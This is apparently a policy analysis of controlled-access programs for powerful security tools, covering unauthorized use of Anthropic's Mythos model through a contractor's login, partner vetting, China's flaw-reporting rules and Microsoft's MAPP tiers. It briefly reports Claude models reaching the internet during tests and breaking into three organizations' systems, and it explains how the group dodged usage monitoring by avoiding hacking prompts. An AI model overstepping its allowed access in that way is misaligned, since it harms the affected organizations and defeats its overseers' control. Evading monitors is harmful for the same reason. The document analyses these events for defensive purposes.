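Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the unauthorized use on April 21. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named because they feared reprisal. The person supplied screenshots and demonstrated the model live. The users belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members look for information about unreleased AI models.

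According to an extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group combined a contractor's access with information from an earlier data breach at another company. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them for that work. Bloomberg withheld the name of the company that hired this member.

Bloomberg's wording suggests that this member was also its anonymous source. If so, the source knew firsthand how the group got in, but also had a job to lose and a strong reason to describe the group as harmless.

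The group used the model where it was already running, much as a Glasswing partner would, so Anthropic could still shut the group out. Hart, in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, an article for The Verge, also distinguished unauthorized use from theft of the model. Some coverage, including the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, described the incident as a leak of the model itself, which could suggest that copies were circulating.

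### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said the same day that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a third-party vendor environment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. A day later, CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that the company had so far detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems.

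In these statements, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the group had used Mythos. The access is hard to doubt because Bloomberg's source had shown the model running, but the source's other claims have less support.

| Claim | Who made it | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could use Mythos | Anonymous source | Live demonstration and screenshots |
| They had used it since April 7 | Anonymous source | The source's account, perhaps backed by the screenshots |
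| They never used it for hacking | Anonymous source | The source's word |
| They could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | Anonymous source | The source's word |
| The incident did not reach Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic | Early results of its own investigation |

Anthropic's assurance about its own systems presumably meant only that nobody had gone on to break into the rest of its network. Glasswing partners used Mythos on computers belonging to Anthropic or a cloud provider, so the group must have sent its requests to such computers too. Anthropic was also only a day into the investigation when it gave the assurance.

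Anthropic had reason to choose its words carefully because it was suing the US Department of Defense for blacklisting it as a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* pointed out that the central issue in the dispute was how safely the company's AI could be controlled.

The source said the group had sent Mythos no prompts related to cybersecurity and had tried tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection. This is plausible, because people planning an attack would be unlikely to demonstrate their access to a reporter. But the live demonstration showed only what the model did that day, and the source may not have known how every other member used it. Anthropic could check the claim if it kept records of the group's requests.

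Bloomberg attributed to its source the claim that the group also used other unreleased Claude models. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) then stated as fact that the group used them regularly. If the claim is true, the weakness was probably in how Anthropic generally gave its vendors access, and securing Mythos alone would not have fixed it.

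### A supplier, not a partner

Anthropic uses a small number of outside vendors to help develop its models. Evaluators often need to test a model before any customer has access to it. Like the HackerOne employee who stole bug reports, the member who worked for a contractor began with access the job required.

Anthropic's selection of Glasswing partners could not have prevented the unauthorized use, because the member's access came from evaluation work. None of the reports suggests that the contractor also belonged to Glasswing, but outsiders cannot check, because there was no full public list of participants, according to Tech Brew's *random discord group got anthropic mythos before cisa* (2026).

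The reports describe the vendor environment differently. An AFP report in Daily Sabah called it a system reserved for Anthropic's external vendors. The Next Web suggested that the group had exploited a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor that held login credentials. If the vendor ran the environment, its security may have been at fault, and Anthropic may have seen little of what happened there. If Anthropic ran it, the company had given a contractor's login more access than the work required. Either way, Anthropic was responsible for deciding which vendors could access Mythos.

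Hart argued that Anthropic should have seen the problem coming, because the data breach at the other company was public knowledge before the Mythos announcement. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told him that this was an "entirely imaginable" kind of failure that the industry had dealt with routinely for 20 years. Pia Hüsch of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, was more forgiving about the underlying weakness, saying that no company is ever completely secure and that people are often the weakest link. Still, Anthropic had been warned, and although it did not cause the breach, it could have assumed that outsiders had the exposed information and prepared for that before announcing the model.

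Access through an evaluator can also be more dangerous than a customer's access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes later incidents in which the company had deliberately run Claude models without cyber safeguards for testing, some of them in a third party's evaluation environment. Someone who got into such an environment might get fewer refusals than an ordinary user. Anthropic has not said whether safeguards were active on the version of Mythos that the Discord group used.

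### Who noticed, and when the access ended

According to Hart, a reporter uncovered the access before Anthropic did. This is consistent with Anthropic's reference to "a report claiming" the access. Anthropic's monitoring probably missed the group for two weeks. The company might instead have noticed earlier and kept quiet while it watched them, but that would have meant leaving outsiders with a model it considered too dangerous to release.

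Olejnik said that Anthropic could "log and track model use", which should have made it possible to stop unauthorized users, especially with so few authorized ones. But the group had reportedly avoided the requests most likely to attract attention, and a filter that looks for hacking would not flag a request to build a simple website.

Checking who was using the model might have worked better than checking what they asked for. Apart from Anthropic's vendors, only about 50 outside organizations were supposed to have access to Mythos in April, through Glasswing. A session from anywhere else should have stood out. But if the contractor's staff were also testing Mythos, a few more sessions under the same login could have looked like ordinary work. To spot them, Anthropic would have needed to know which people at the contractor were supposed to be using the model, and when.

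Anthropic does not appear to have published findings on the April incident, or said who detected the access or when it ended. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in Fortune on April 23 that the group still had access, but he was citing Bloomberg's report from two days earlier. The access therefore lasted about 14 days if Anthropic ended it as soon as Bloomberg's report appeared, and longer if Anthropic first had to identify the accounts the group was using.

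Anthropic later gave much more detail about a different problem. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, explained how Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. A month later, the company described its security changes and said it planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A similar report on the April case, in which people gained unauthorized access to a model, could settle whether the group ever used Mythos for hacking and whether it had reached other models.

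### What the group could have done

Two weeks was enough time to do serious damage. The Next Web reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos to find flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning. On the day the story broke, Mozilla said it had used a preview of the model to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox. Anyone else with access to Mythos could have searched Firefox for the same flaws, possibly before users had the fixes.

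If the source's account is accurate, the group caused no harm mainly because it had no interest in doing so. Hüsch said it "does initially seem a bit lucky" that there were no serious consequences. She added that a wide range of people would want access to such a model, some of them very well funded.

No attack has been documented, but that does not prove there was none. A member could have used Mythos to find a flaw and exploited it months later, and the victim would probably have had no way to connect the attack with Mythos. Anthropic's records, if complete, would be much better evidence than the lack of a known victim.

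### Was a leak inevitable?

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software-security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the unauthorized use "was bound to happen." He thought thousands of people at the roughly 40 companies in the scheme probably had access to Mythos, and that each addition to the group made it more likely that the model would reach someone who should not have it.

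His general point is sound, but the April case is a poor example of it, because the group got in through a vendor. Anthropic could have had the same contractor even if it had admitted only five partners. To estimate the risk, it would have to count everyone who can reach the model, including vendors' staff, not only the partners it announces.

Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June despite the incident. The company declined to name the new organizations, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

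One incident cannot show how often such leaks happen. No report has blamed a Glasswing partner for a leak in the first two weeks, but that is weak evidence that the partners were safe. If each of 50 partners independently had a 6 percent chance of leaking access in that time, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none did. At 2 percent each, the chance of no leaks would be more than a third. The evidence is weaker still because a leak could have gone unnoticed, and the public learned of this incident only because a person involved talked to a reporter.

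Lindner also said that if a random online forum had got access to Mythos, "it's already been breached by China." He offered no evidence, but his reasoning seems to be that a well-funded intelligence service could do whatever a few hobbyists could. That makes Chinese access plausible, but one of the hobbyists already worked for a contractor, an advantage that skill and money do not automatically provide. China's agencies would have had to recruit or impersonate such a person, or find another way in, within two weeks of the announcement. If they did, they had good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of any public sign of it is only slight evidence against Lindner's claim.

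## Vetting: whom to admit, and what they may be forced to share

A partner that signs a non-disclosure agreement may intend to keep a flaw secret and still be unable to, because some governments require companies to report the flaws they learn of. Vetting therefore has to cover a partner's legal duties as well as its honesty, both before and after admission.

### China's two-day rule

In July 2021 China's industry ministry, internet regulator and Ministry of Public Security jointly issued rules on flaws in "network products", which include both hardware and software. The rules took effect that September and require companies that provide these products to report any flaw in them to the industry ministry within two days. The report must include the version affected, how the flaw works and what harm it could do.

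The rules also limit whom researchers may tell. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the product's maker has a fix, unless the ministries agree to release it early, and they may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. A researcher in China may therefore report a Windows flaw to Microsoft, but apparently not to an American coordinator such as CERT/CC.

The fines are small for a large company. According to Duan and Xie's *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (2021), they range from 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, roughly $7,000 to $70,000, and apply only if a company refuses to correct its conduct or causes serious consequences. These amounts may be out of date, because China amended the underlying law in October 2025, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

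The industry ministry can also pressure companies in other ways. On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation. Log4j is a free component, maintained by Apache, that programs use to record their activity. By one estimate, the flaw left a tenth of all digital systems vulnerable. By December 9, Chen had also warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw on security forums. Later that month, the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about threats, apparently because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

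*Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded that the ministry appeared to have punished Alibaba for following something close to best practice. The suspension was mild, but Alibaba Cloud promised to improve its compliance, and other Chinese firms could see what the ministry expected. In this case, an employee of a Chinese company told the people who could fix the flaw before telling the state.

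### Does the duty cover Microsoft's warnings?

A Chinese security firm in MAPP learns of flaws in Microsoft's products rather than its own, so whether it must report them depends on how broadly one reads the rules.

The text supports a narrow reading of the reporting duty. According to *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021), the duty begins when a provider discovers a flaw or is "informed of" it, so a tip from outside counts. But the flaw must be in the provider's own product. The rules only encourage people to report flaws in other companies' products to the government, and Duan and Xie draw the same distinction. On this reading, a Chinese antivirus firm could lawfully withhold Microsoft's warning from the government.

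Other sources describe the duty more broadly. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by a commission that advises the US Congress, says it covers all flaws that companies and researchers discover. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says the two-day deadline also applies to companies that operate networks. That could affect partners such as Alibaba and Tencent if they run Microsoft's software on their own networks.

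Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, also for the Atlantic Council, wrote that companies must report flaws in products they make or use. In a footnote, they wrote more tentatively that researchers who find flaws in other companies' code "seem" to have the same duty. Their example, the Alibaba case, is weak support. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry had more likely relied on a clause in its contract with Alibaba than on the new rules. Alibaba's own services may also have contained Log4j, in which case it would have had to report the flaw even if the rules covered only products a company makes or uses.

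The narrow reading probably fits the text better, but a firm that depends on the ministry's goodwill may report more than the text requires. Scott and colleagues called the ambiguity "seemingly purposeful".

Even on the widest reading, the two-day deadline would rarely force a partner to report before the patch. A partner with 24 hours' notice would have until a day after Patch Tuesday, so a leak before the patch would have been a choice or a response to informal pressure. Longer notice makes the duty much more dangerous. If a Chinese firm was among those that Microsoft told about the SharePoint flaws on June 24, 2025, the widest reading would have required it to report them by June 26, twelve days before the patch.

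### How reports can reach Chinese intelligence

The industry ministry must pass the reports it receives to the Ministry of Public Security and to CNCERT/CC, China's national center for computer emergencies. Cary and Del Rosso traced where the reports could go next by studying the center's database and the organizations that receive data from it.

Those organizations are supposed to use the data to protect their customers. But they include the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. Adam Kozy, the founder of SinaCyber, told the same US commission that the bureau's role in China's search for flaws was "providing better exploits and tooling" (Kozy (2022)).

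The Ministry of State Security also runs its own flaw database, which private companies supply directly as "technical support units". Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 such companies in 2023, up from 15 in 2016. They calculated from the membership requirements that these companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. They considered it almost certain that the ministry evaluates these flaws for use in attacks.

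Vulnerabilities can also reach the Chinese government through hacking contests. At Pwn2Own, where Khoa demonstrated his SharePoint attack, contestants' findings go to the software makers. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that a 2018 regulation requires participants in Chinese contests to report to the government first. It quoted Dakota Cary, the SentinelOne specialist and co-author of *Sleight of hand*, as saying that in practice "vulnerabilities were passed to the state for use in operations".

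The evidence that Chinese intelligence can see reported flaws is stronger than the evidence of how often it uses them. In 2017 Recorded Future, an American security company, examined 300 flaws and found that the Ministry of State Security had probably delayed the publication of several. The company had picked flaws with unusual delays or links to Chinese hacking groups, so the study cannot show how common such delays were. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the new reporting rules a likely cause. But Cary and Del Rosso pointed out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

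Cary and Del Rosso also considered whether security firms might use the industry ministry's database to build detection rules before a patch exists, much as MAPP partners do. They could not confirm that security firms can read the database's reports. One foreign company that submitted flaws in its own products told them it received no reports in return about flaws others had found in those products.

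### What the partner list shows

Microsoft publishes the names of its MAPP partners, so outsiders can check them against other records. In mid-2025 The Wire China found 19 Chinese companies among roughly 100 partners. Twelve of the 19 were technical support units for the Ministry of State Security's database, and ten of those were in the top tier.

Companies in the top tier must supply a set number of flaws each year. The Wire China reported a quota of 20, at least three of them critical. Two years earlier, Cary and Del Rosso had reported 35, at least five of them critical. The ministry may have lowered the requirement, or one account may be wrong. Either way, these companies have promised to keep Microsoft's early warnings secret while also promising to supply other vulnerabilities to an intelligence service.

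Some of the 19 have closer connections to the state or to hackers:

- **Legendsec** is a subsidiary of the security firm Qi An Xin, which owned 13 percent of i-Soon, a company that hacks for hire. Legendsec also won a contract to build part of the system that the industry ministry now uses to share reports of security incidents.
- **Venustech** hired many former "patriotic" hackers, who broke into foreign systems out of nationalism, and is now under the control of the telephone company China Mobile.
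- **NSFOCUS** was founded by members of the Green Army, China's first group of such hackers.

These ties show that the state has ways to ask a company for information and that the company has reasons to agree, but they don't show that any of the companies passed along Microsoft's guidance. A support unit can meet its quota with flaws its own researchers find, and the ministry's database doesn't record which company supplied which flaw.

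The list is also a poor guide to which partner might have leaked. Top-tier members must employ at least 20 researchers who look for flaws, so a firm's place on the list partly reflects its size and skill. If honest and dishonest firms are equally likely to be support units, being one is not evidence of a firm's honesty or dishonesty. Absence from the list is not very reassuring either. Alibaba was not among the twelve, yet the industry ministry had punished it for reporting a flaw to the wrong people first.

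Former hackers on the staff are even weaker evidence, because security companies everywhere hire them for their skills.

### Should Microsoft keep its Chinese partners?

Excluding Chinese security firms would leave many of their customers without early protection, and attackers could use those customers' hacked computers to attack people in other countries. China has nearly a fifth of the program's partners but brings in less than 2 percent of Microsoft's revenue. That gap doesn't by itself make the Chinese share excessive, because revenue is a poor measure of how many people need protection.

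Kozy told The Wire China that having Chinese partners was "still a good thing" because it gave the United States "a lot more visibility into what China is able to do". He did not explain how. One possible source is the telemetry that partners must send to Microsoft, which shows attacks on their customers. But he also thought Microsoft had done too little to find out which partners behaved responsibly, and he wanted China to face consequences for betraying trust.

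Mei Danowski, who writes a newsletter on China's security industry, defended the inclusion of Venustech and NSFOCUS, two of the most controversial members. She said they were among the country's oldest security companies and had large businesses abroad, so it was "reasonable for Microsoft to choose them" if they were not under sanctions. A large foreign business gives a firm something to lose, but the firm probably has more to lose at home. The absence of sanctions is also weak evidence that a firm can be trusted, because governments write sanctions lists for their own purposes and may not know about a leak.

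Cary acknowledged that Microsoft had to balance protecting users in China against the risk of helping attackers. His main argument against the partners is that they face predictable pressure from the state. A company that needs government contracts, licenses and goodwill can expect the state to ask for what it knows, and would be unwise to refuse.

Cary's argument is stronger when a program shares detailed information well before a patch. The program cannot rely on a partner to resist its own government month after month, and would rarely find out if the partner gave in. Kozy's argument is a good reason to keep some connection with Chinese firms, but telemetry and customer protection do not require giving those firms proof-of-concept code.

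There is some evidence that cutting ties has drawbacks. Scott and colleagues studied public credits for reported flaws and found that reports from China to Microsoft had declined. They could not determine whether the cause was the reporting rules, American sanctions on Chinese technology companies, or both. Qihoo 360, which Microsoft removed from MAPP after US export controls, once found so many flaws that Apple's security notices mention it more than 300 times. If companies like that stop reporting flaws to software makers, some flaws will go unfixed for longer.

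Microsoft has applicants declare any obligations to report flaws, and it now partially excludes those under mandatory disclosure laws by limiting them to the program's lowest tier. They get a general description of the flaws six hours before the patch. In August 2025 Microsoft had said they would get it at the same time as the patch, so the current terms are slightly more generous.

The phrase "any obligations" is broad enough that it should cover a support unit's quota, which is a condition of membership and not a law. Microsoft can look up a country's laws, but it relies on the applicant to declare other obligations, and a private agreement with an intelligence service may leave no public trace.

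Microsoft had admitted Chinese partners for years before the 2021 rules changed what their government could demand of them. By 2022 it suspected that the rules were helping Chinese hackers, but it did not restrict these partners until July 2025, nearly four years after the rules took effect. A program that vets only new applicants would miss rule changes that affect existing partners.

### What AI companies' checks establish

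OpenAI and Anthropic's trusted-access schemes start by checking who an applicant is and, for higher levels of access, what security work the applicant does. These checks can stop a rejected applicant from reapplying under an invented name, and they give the company somebody to hold responsible. They reveal much less about who else might get the results.

| Check | What it establishes | What it can miss |
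|---|---|---|
| Government photo ID | The applicant is a real person | The person's employer, clients and government |
| Hardware security key | Whoever logs in has the key | Whether the owner has lent it to somebody |
| Company registration | The organization legally exists | Who controls it, and which contractors do the work |
| Record of security work | The applicant has relevant skills | What the applicant will do with the model |
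| Declaration of reporting duties | The duties the applicant admits to | Informal pressure, and laws passed later |

China's mandatory reporting rules apply to companies that provide network products in China, wherever they have their headquarters. Cary and Del Rosso found a handful of foreign firms among those submitting flaws in their own industrial control products. An American or European member of Project Glasswing that sells software in China might therefore have to report the flaws that Claude Mythos finds in it. It is unclear from the text of the rules whether the duty would apply when the company's engineers find the flaw outside China.

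This duty could do more harm when a flaw is found with a model than it does in MAPP. In the earlier example, the maker of the accounting program learned of the flaw on day 5 and published the patch on day 45. If the maker also sold the program in China, it would have to file a report by day 7, giving Chinese officials the details 38 days before customers had a patch. The small firm that found the flaw could still pass every check in the table, because the duty would fall on the maker, which might never have applied to the AI company for access.

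An AI company can't do much about a maker it has never vetted, but it should ask its own users where they sell their products and whether any law or contract would oblige them to report what they find. A user who declares such a duty isn't necessarily untrustworthy, but the answer tells the company which findings might reach a government, and how soon.

Ownership is harder to check, because a search for Legendsec's name alone would not reveal its parent's stake in i-Soon. Owners also change. H3C, another of the Chinese MAPP partners, began as a joint venture between Huawei and the American company 3Com, and now belongs to Tsinghua Unigroup and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. An AI company could require members to report a change of control within a few days, and suspend access until it has checked the new owner.

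Subcontractors need the same attention, as the unauthorized use of Mythos showed in April 2026. A company can meet every admission requirement and then hire an outside tester unknown to Anthropic or OpenAI. Naming each user would help, provided the member includes contractors and updates the list when somebody leaves.

### Vetting people and vetting organizations

It is easier to establish who an individual is than to predict what they will do. An individual has a passport and a work history that others can check, but usually has no security department to notice a stolen password and no colleague who might object to a suspicious request. Someone in debt could sell access or findings without anyone close to the work knowing.

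An organization has more to lose than an individual, and it can supervise its staff. It may keep its own records, separate duties and discipline employees who break the rules. But approving an organization means trusting its hiring. Anthropic's Red Team tier allows up to 75 users per organization, and checking the company's registration doesn't vet those users. The organization may also replace half of them within a few years.

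It would probably be best to vet both organizations and individual users. The AI company would review the organization's ownership, legal duties and security, and the organization would verify each user and answer for their conduct. Individual checks would still fail sometimes, as HackerOne's background check on a dishonest employee did.

AI companies' own employees can pose the same risk. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Trump administration, points out that staff use new models for months before outsiders get them. It estimates that in early 2026 internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. An AI company that vets its customers closely but gives hundreds of its own staff unrestricted access has a large gap in its vetting.

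The institute's evidence about which employees are dangerous is weaker. It relies on the number of foreign researchers, especially Chinese nationals, and on past espionage cases. Nationality can indicate that a government might pressure someone or their family, but most people under such pressure never steal anything, and citizens can be spies too. As with the MAPP partners, exposure to pressure is a reason to take precautions with the job, but it doesn't prove disloyalty.

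### Who should decide?

At present, AI companies mostly decide whom to admit. They know their models best and can change their terms quickly. But they also sell to the companies they admit and compete with some of those they refuse, and outsiders can rarely check their reasons. Microsoft's published partner list allowed The Wire China to examine who was receiving its warnings. Outsiders can't do the same for Project Glasswing, because Anthropic has withheld the names of many participants. Withholding names does, however, make it harder for attackers to pick a target.

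Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, has proposed public standards called "Responsible Advanced Access". They would set out who is eligible, what participants must do, the order in which they get access, who coordinates the process, and what happens to those who break the rules. Eligibility would depend on risk, such as whether disrupting an organization would endanger public safety or the economy.

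The proposal gives three reasons for taking the decision away from individual companies. No AI company knows all the technology used in power grids, telephone networks and banks, so a company deciding alone may leave out a whole industry. Unexplained choices may give some firms an advantage over competitors and cause mistrust. And releasing findings faster than defenders can handle them may slow repairs.

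All four authors work at Comcast, a large American cable company that could benefit from broader access for network operators. That doesn't invalidate their argument about coverage, because a model maker may well know less about cable equipment than Comcast does.

The authors take coordinated disclosure as their model, pointing out that shared rules for reporting flaws made researchers and software companies less hostile to each other. The comparison supports public rules more than public control over admission, since Microsoft follows the norms of coordinated disclosure but still picks its own MAPP partners. Public criteria would give a rejected applicant grounds to challenge the decision, but they would not by themselves reveal an applicant's secret agreement with an intelligence service, and a dishonest applicant could use them to work out what to put on the form.

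US Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026, takes a different approach. It sets up a voluntary framework in which AI companies give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Agencies including the National Security Agency and the Treasury are to develop a classified test to determine which models qualify, according to the America First Policy Institute, which welcomed the order.

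The order therefore settles who gets access first, but not which banks, hospitals or researchers should come next or how AI companies should vet them. Early government testing could identify dangerous abilities before partners get a model, and agencies may have intelligence about a partner's foreign ties that no company has. But those agencies would also learn of powerful tools for finding flaws before most defenders do, and some of them collect flaws for spying. American officials worry about the same thing in China, though the Chinese rules are compulsory and concern flaws, while the order is voluntary and concerns models.

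*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, objects mainly to the secrecy, because outsiders cannot see the threshold that brings a model under the framework. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act is a published law that specifies when the EU's AI Office may demand information and evaluate models. For any tiered scheme, RUSI asks "who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and with what recourse". It also doubts how voluntary the American framework is, since the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models ten days after the order.

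Companies, a public body and governments can each do something the others can't. Companies can judge an application quickly and see how the user behaves afterward. A public body could set minimum criteria and hear appeals, without choosing the members itself. Governments can warn about a foreign intelligence connection that an applicant has concealed. A company could still keep individual names and the signs of fraud it looks for confidential while publishing its criteria and the number of applicants it refuses.

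### The cost of refusing applicants

Strict vetting does harm even when every refusal seems reasonable. A hospital's software supplier that is refused access will find fewer of the flaws in its own software, and those flaws may endanger patients more than a dishonest partner elsewhere would. Vetting mistakes probably do the most harm to small firms and independent researchers, who have fewer documents to prove what they do, and to people in countries that American companies know little about.

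Refused applicants can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries toward them, and notes that Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most downloaded family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Singapore's national AI program builds on Qwen, and Huawei markets the Chinese model DeepSeek in Africa and Latin America.

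These countries and companies chose models for many purposes, so the examples don't show how many security researchers switched because an AI company turned them down. But a rejected researcher has a clear incentive to switch, especially one who needs a model today and can't learn why the application failed. Someone who switches to a downloaded model may do the same honest work with somewhat weaker tools, but the AI company can no longer see misuse or cut off access.

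Refusing an applicant access to a model achieves more the further that model is ahead of freely available ones. RUSI reports that some open models are approaching the best closed ones on security tests, although closed models still have an advantage in the hardest exploitation work. Refusing a dubious applicant the most capable model can still deny them important help with that work, but refusing them help with routine malware analysis probably achieves little, since free models can do much of it.

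## Compartmentalization: limiting what each partner receives

A program can admit a partner without trusting it with everything. It can leave out the most dangerous details, send them closer to the patch's release, or forbid the partner to share them. These limits reduce the damage from a leak even when nobody knows which partner will cause it, but they also make the program less useful to partners that keep their promises.

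### Microsoft's four tiers

MAPP limits both what partners receive and when they receive it. In July 2026 Microsoft listed four tiers:

| Tier | Notice before the patch | What partners receive | Who belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Six hours | A general description, without proof-of-concept code | Partners under mandatory disclosure laws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Detailed guidance, occasionally with proof-of-concept code | Partners with no such obligation |
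| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | Five days | The same | Experienced partners that share threat data and deploy protections effectively |
| Validate | Not stated | Guidance to test before the others get it | Invited partners |

Microsoft's FAQ is inconsistent about where new partners start. Its table puts them all in Entry, but its text puts them in Entry+ unless a disclosure law applies to them. If the table is right, a new firm has to earn its 24 hours of advance notice, and Microsoft can first watch how the firm handles less sensitive material.

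Microsoft used to give the lowest tier more. Its earlier rules had three tiers, gave even the lowest 24 hours' notice, and set no condition about reporting duties. A firm could reach the ANS tier by participating for long enough and sharing threat information.

Validate partners had the longest notice. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft expands bug info-sharing programme* put it at up to a couple of weeks in 2013, but it was longer in the Exchange case. Microsoft notified its top tier around February 18, 2021, about 19 days before the patch release then planned for March 9. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative said in 2025 that the first notice normally goes out 14 days before the patch, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. Microsoft's current list gives no figure for Validate, so the two weeks may still apply.

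The three SharePoint notices in 2025 went out 14 days, five days and one day before the patch, matching the scheduled intervals for Validate, ANS and what was then the entry tier.

The Entry tier gives partners six hours' notice, slightly more than the August 2025 restrictions, under which the affected partners would get none, according to Claims Journal. These partners remain members (Microsoft still lists Alibaba, Antiy Labs and DBAPPSecurity), so Microsoft still receives their telemetry about attacks. Chester Wisniewski, a researcher at the security firm Sophos, told Bloomberg in 2021 that Microsoft "uses the programme to its advantage" in this way, according to TechCentral. However, a firm that receives less may put less effort into its reports.

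### What withholding the code achieves

A partner with proof-of-concept code can use it to test a new detection rule. Partners given only a general description have to wait for the patch and reverse-engineer it, much as security firms did before 2008, when Sourcefire needed about eight hours per flaw. The description should save some of that time by narrowing the search, but the rule will probably still arrive hours after the patch, while attackers are studying the same files.

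Withholding the code would have helped a good deal in 2012, when the leaked file gave attackers a ready-made way to trigger the Windows flaw, but it helps less now. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* (2026) says that an attacker can turn a flaw into a working exploit within hours, and the OCaml maintainer's AI agent did it in under a minute from a rough idea of where to look. A written description may be enough for an attacker with a good model. Much of the protection in the Entry tier therefore comes from the short notice, which gives an attacker at most six hours before customers can start installing the patch.

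In 2013 Microsoft planned a different limit on content. Mike Reavey, then a senior director at its response center, said Validate partners would learn how to spot attacks on the flaws but would not get details of the flaws. This limit protects less than it seems to, because an attacker who sees a rule that blocks a certain kind of malformed request learns what kind to try. By 2021 Naraine was describing Validate in Security Conversations as a tier that offered exploit code before users had fixes. Either Microsoft had widened what it shared, or the two men were describing different parts of the program.

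Microsoft also has a program for organizations that respond to break-ins but don't qualify for MAPP. It gives them a list of malicious web addresses, along with digital fingerprints of Microsoft's own files to help them avoid false alarms, but no early guidance. Reavey called this information "less volatile" and acknowledged that sharing it was still a risk. If the list leaked, attackers could see which of their addresses Microsoft had found and move to new ones, but they would learn nothing about an unpatched flaw.

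Microsoft could also divide its guidance by product, which its published tiers do not do. A firm that only filters email has little use for the details of a Remote Desktop flaw, so withholding them would reduce what the firm could leak while barely affecting its customers' protection. This would help less with firms that sell a full range of security products, since they would still need nearly all the guidance.

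### How much notice partners need

In April 2021 the United States sanctioned Positive Technologies, a Russian security firm and MAPP partner, for allegedly supporting Russian intelligence. The firm denied the accusation. The sanctions came weeks after the Exchange attacks and prompted several calls to reform the program.

The Stack's *Positive Technologies sanctions open a can of worms* reports that Ben Hawkes of Google's Project Zero wanted Microsoft to move its trusted partners to 24 hours' notice and to send everyone else guidance only after the patch. He alleged that MAPP had leaked to attackers ever since it began, but the article gives no evidence for a claim that broad. His better argument was that software companies were asking researchers not to publish proof-of-concept code right after a patch, in case attackers reused it, so in fairness the companies should stop letting such material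 reach attackers before the patch.

Katie Moussouris made the milder proposal of returning to the original 24 hours, which would have kept a head start for every partner. She also hinted that Microsoft had commercial reasons for offering several tiers. Naraine wanted Microsoft to suspend Validate and ANS immediately and rewrite the rules, but thought the entry level could stay.

The case for longer notice dates from 2013, when Microsoft first gave selected partners three business days. Reavey said security vendors had told Microsoft that with more time they could cover more ways of attacking a flaw and cause fewer false positives, which occur when a rule blocks something harmless. Trustwave, one of the firms chosen for longer notice, said the extra days would help it finish its protections before attackers had reverse-engineered the patches (LevelBlue's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, August 2013*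 (2013)). Vendors benefit commercially from early notice, and neither statement included measurements. But false positives are a serious concern, because a bad rule can disrupt work on millions of computers at once. Sourcefire estimated that building a detection took two hours per flaw, but didn't mention testing it on customers' ordinary traffic.

Faster exploit development has since strengthened both sides' arguments. According to Microsoft's data, 38 percent of critical Patch Tuesday exposures stay unpatched for more than five days, so customers need a working rule on the first day. Hawkes's plan would have left most partners without one. But an attacker who receives a leak five days early and needs only a few hours to build an exploit can attack customers for nearly five days before a patch is available.

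Which consideration matters more depends largely on how many people a partner protects. Suppose that cutting a partner's notice from five days to one makes its rules arrive a day after the patch instead of on time. Suppose a leak exposes all of Microsoft's customers for the whole notice period, and each day of exposure does the same harm. The longer notice then saves the partner's own customers one day of exposure every month, but exposes all of Microsoft's customers for four extra days whenever the partner leaks.

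For a firm that protects a tenth of Microsoft's customers, longer notice is worthwhile if the firm leaks fewer than one in 40 of its monthly notices. For a firm that protects one customer in 10,000, the threshold is one in 40,000. The assumptions are crude. In particular, a leaked flaw usually reaches fewer attackers than a published patch, which would make both thresholds more lenient but would not change the thousandfold difference between them.

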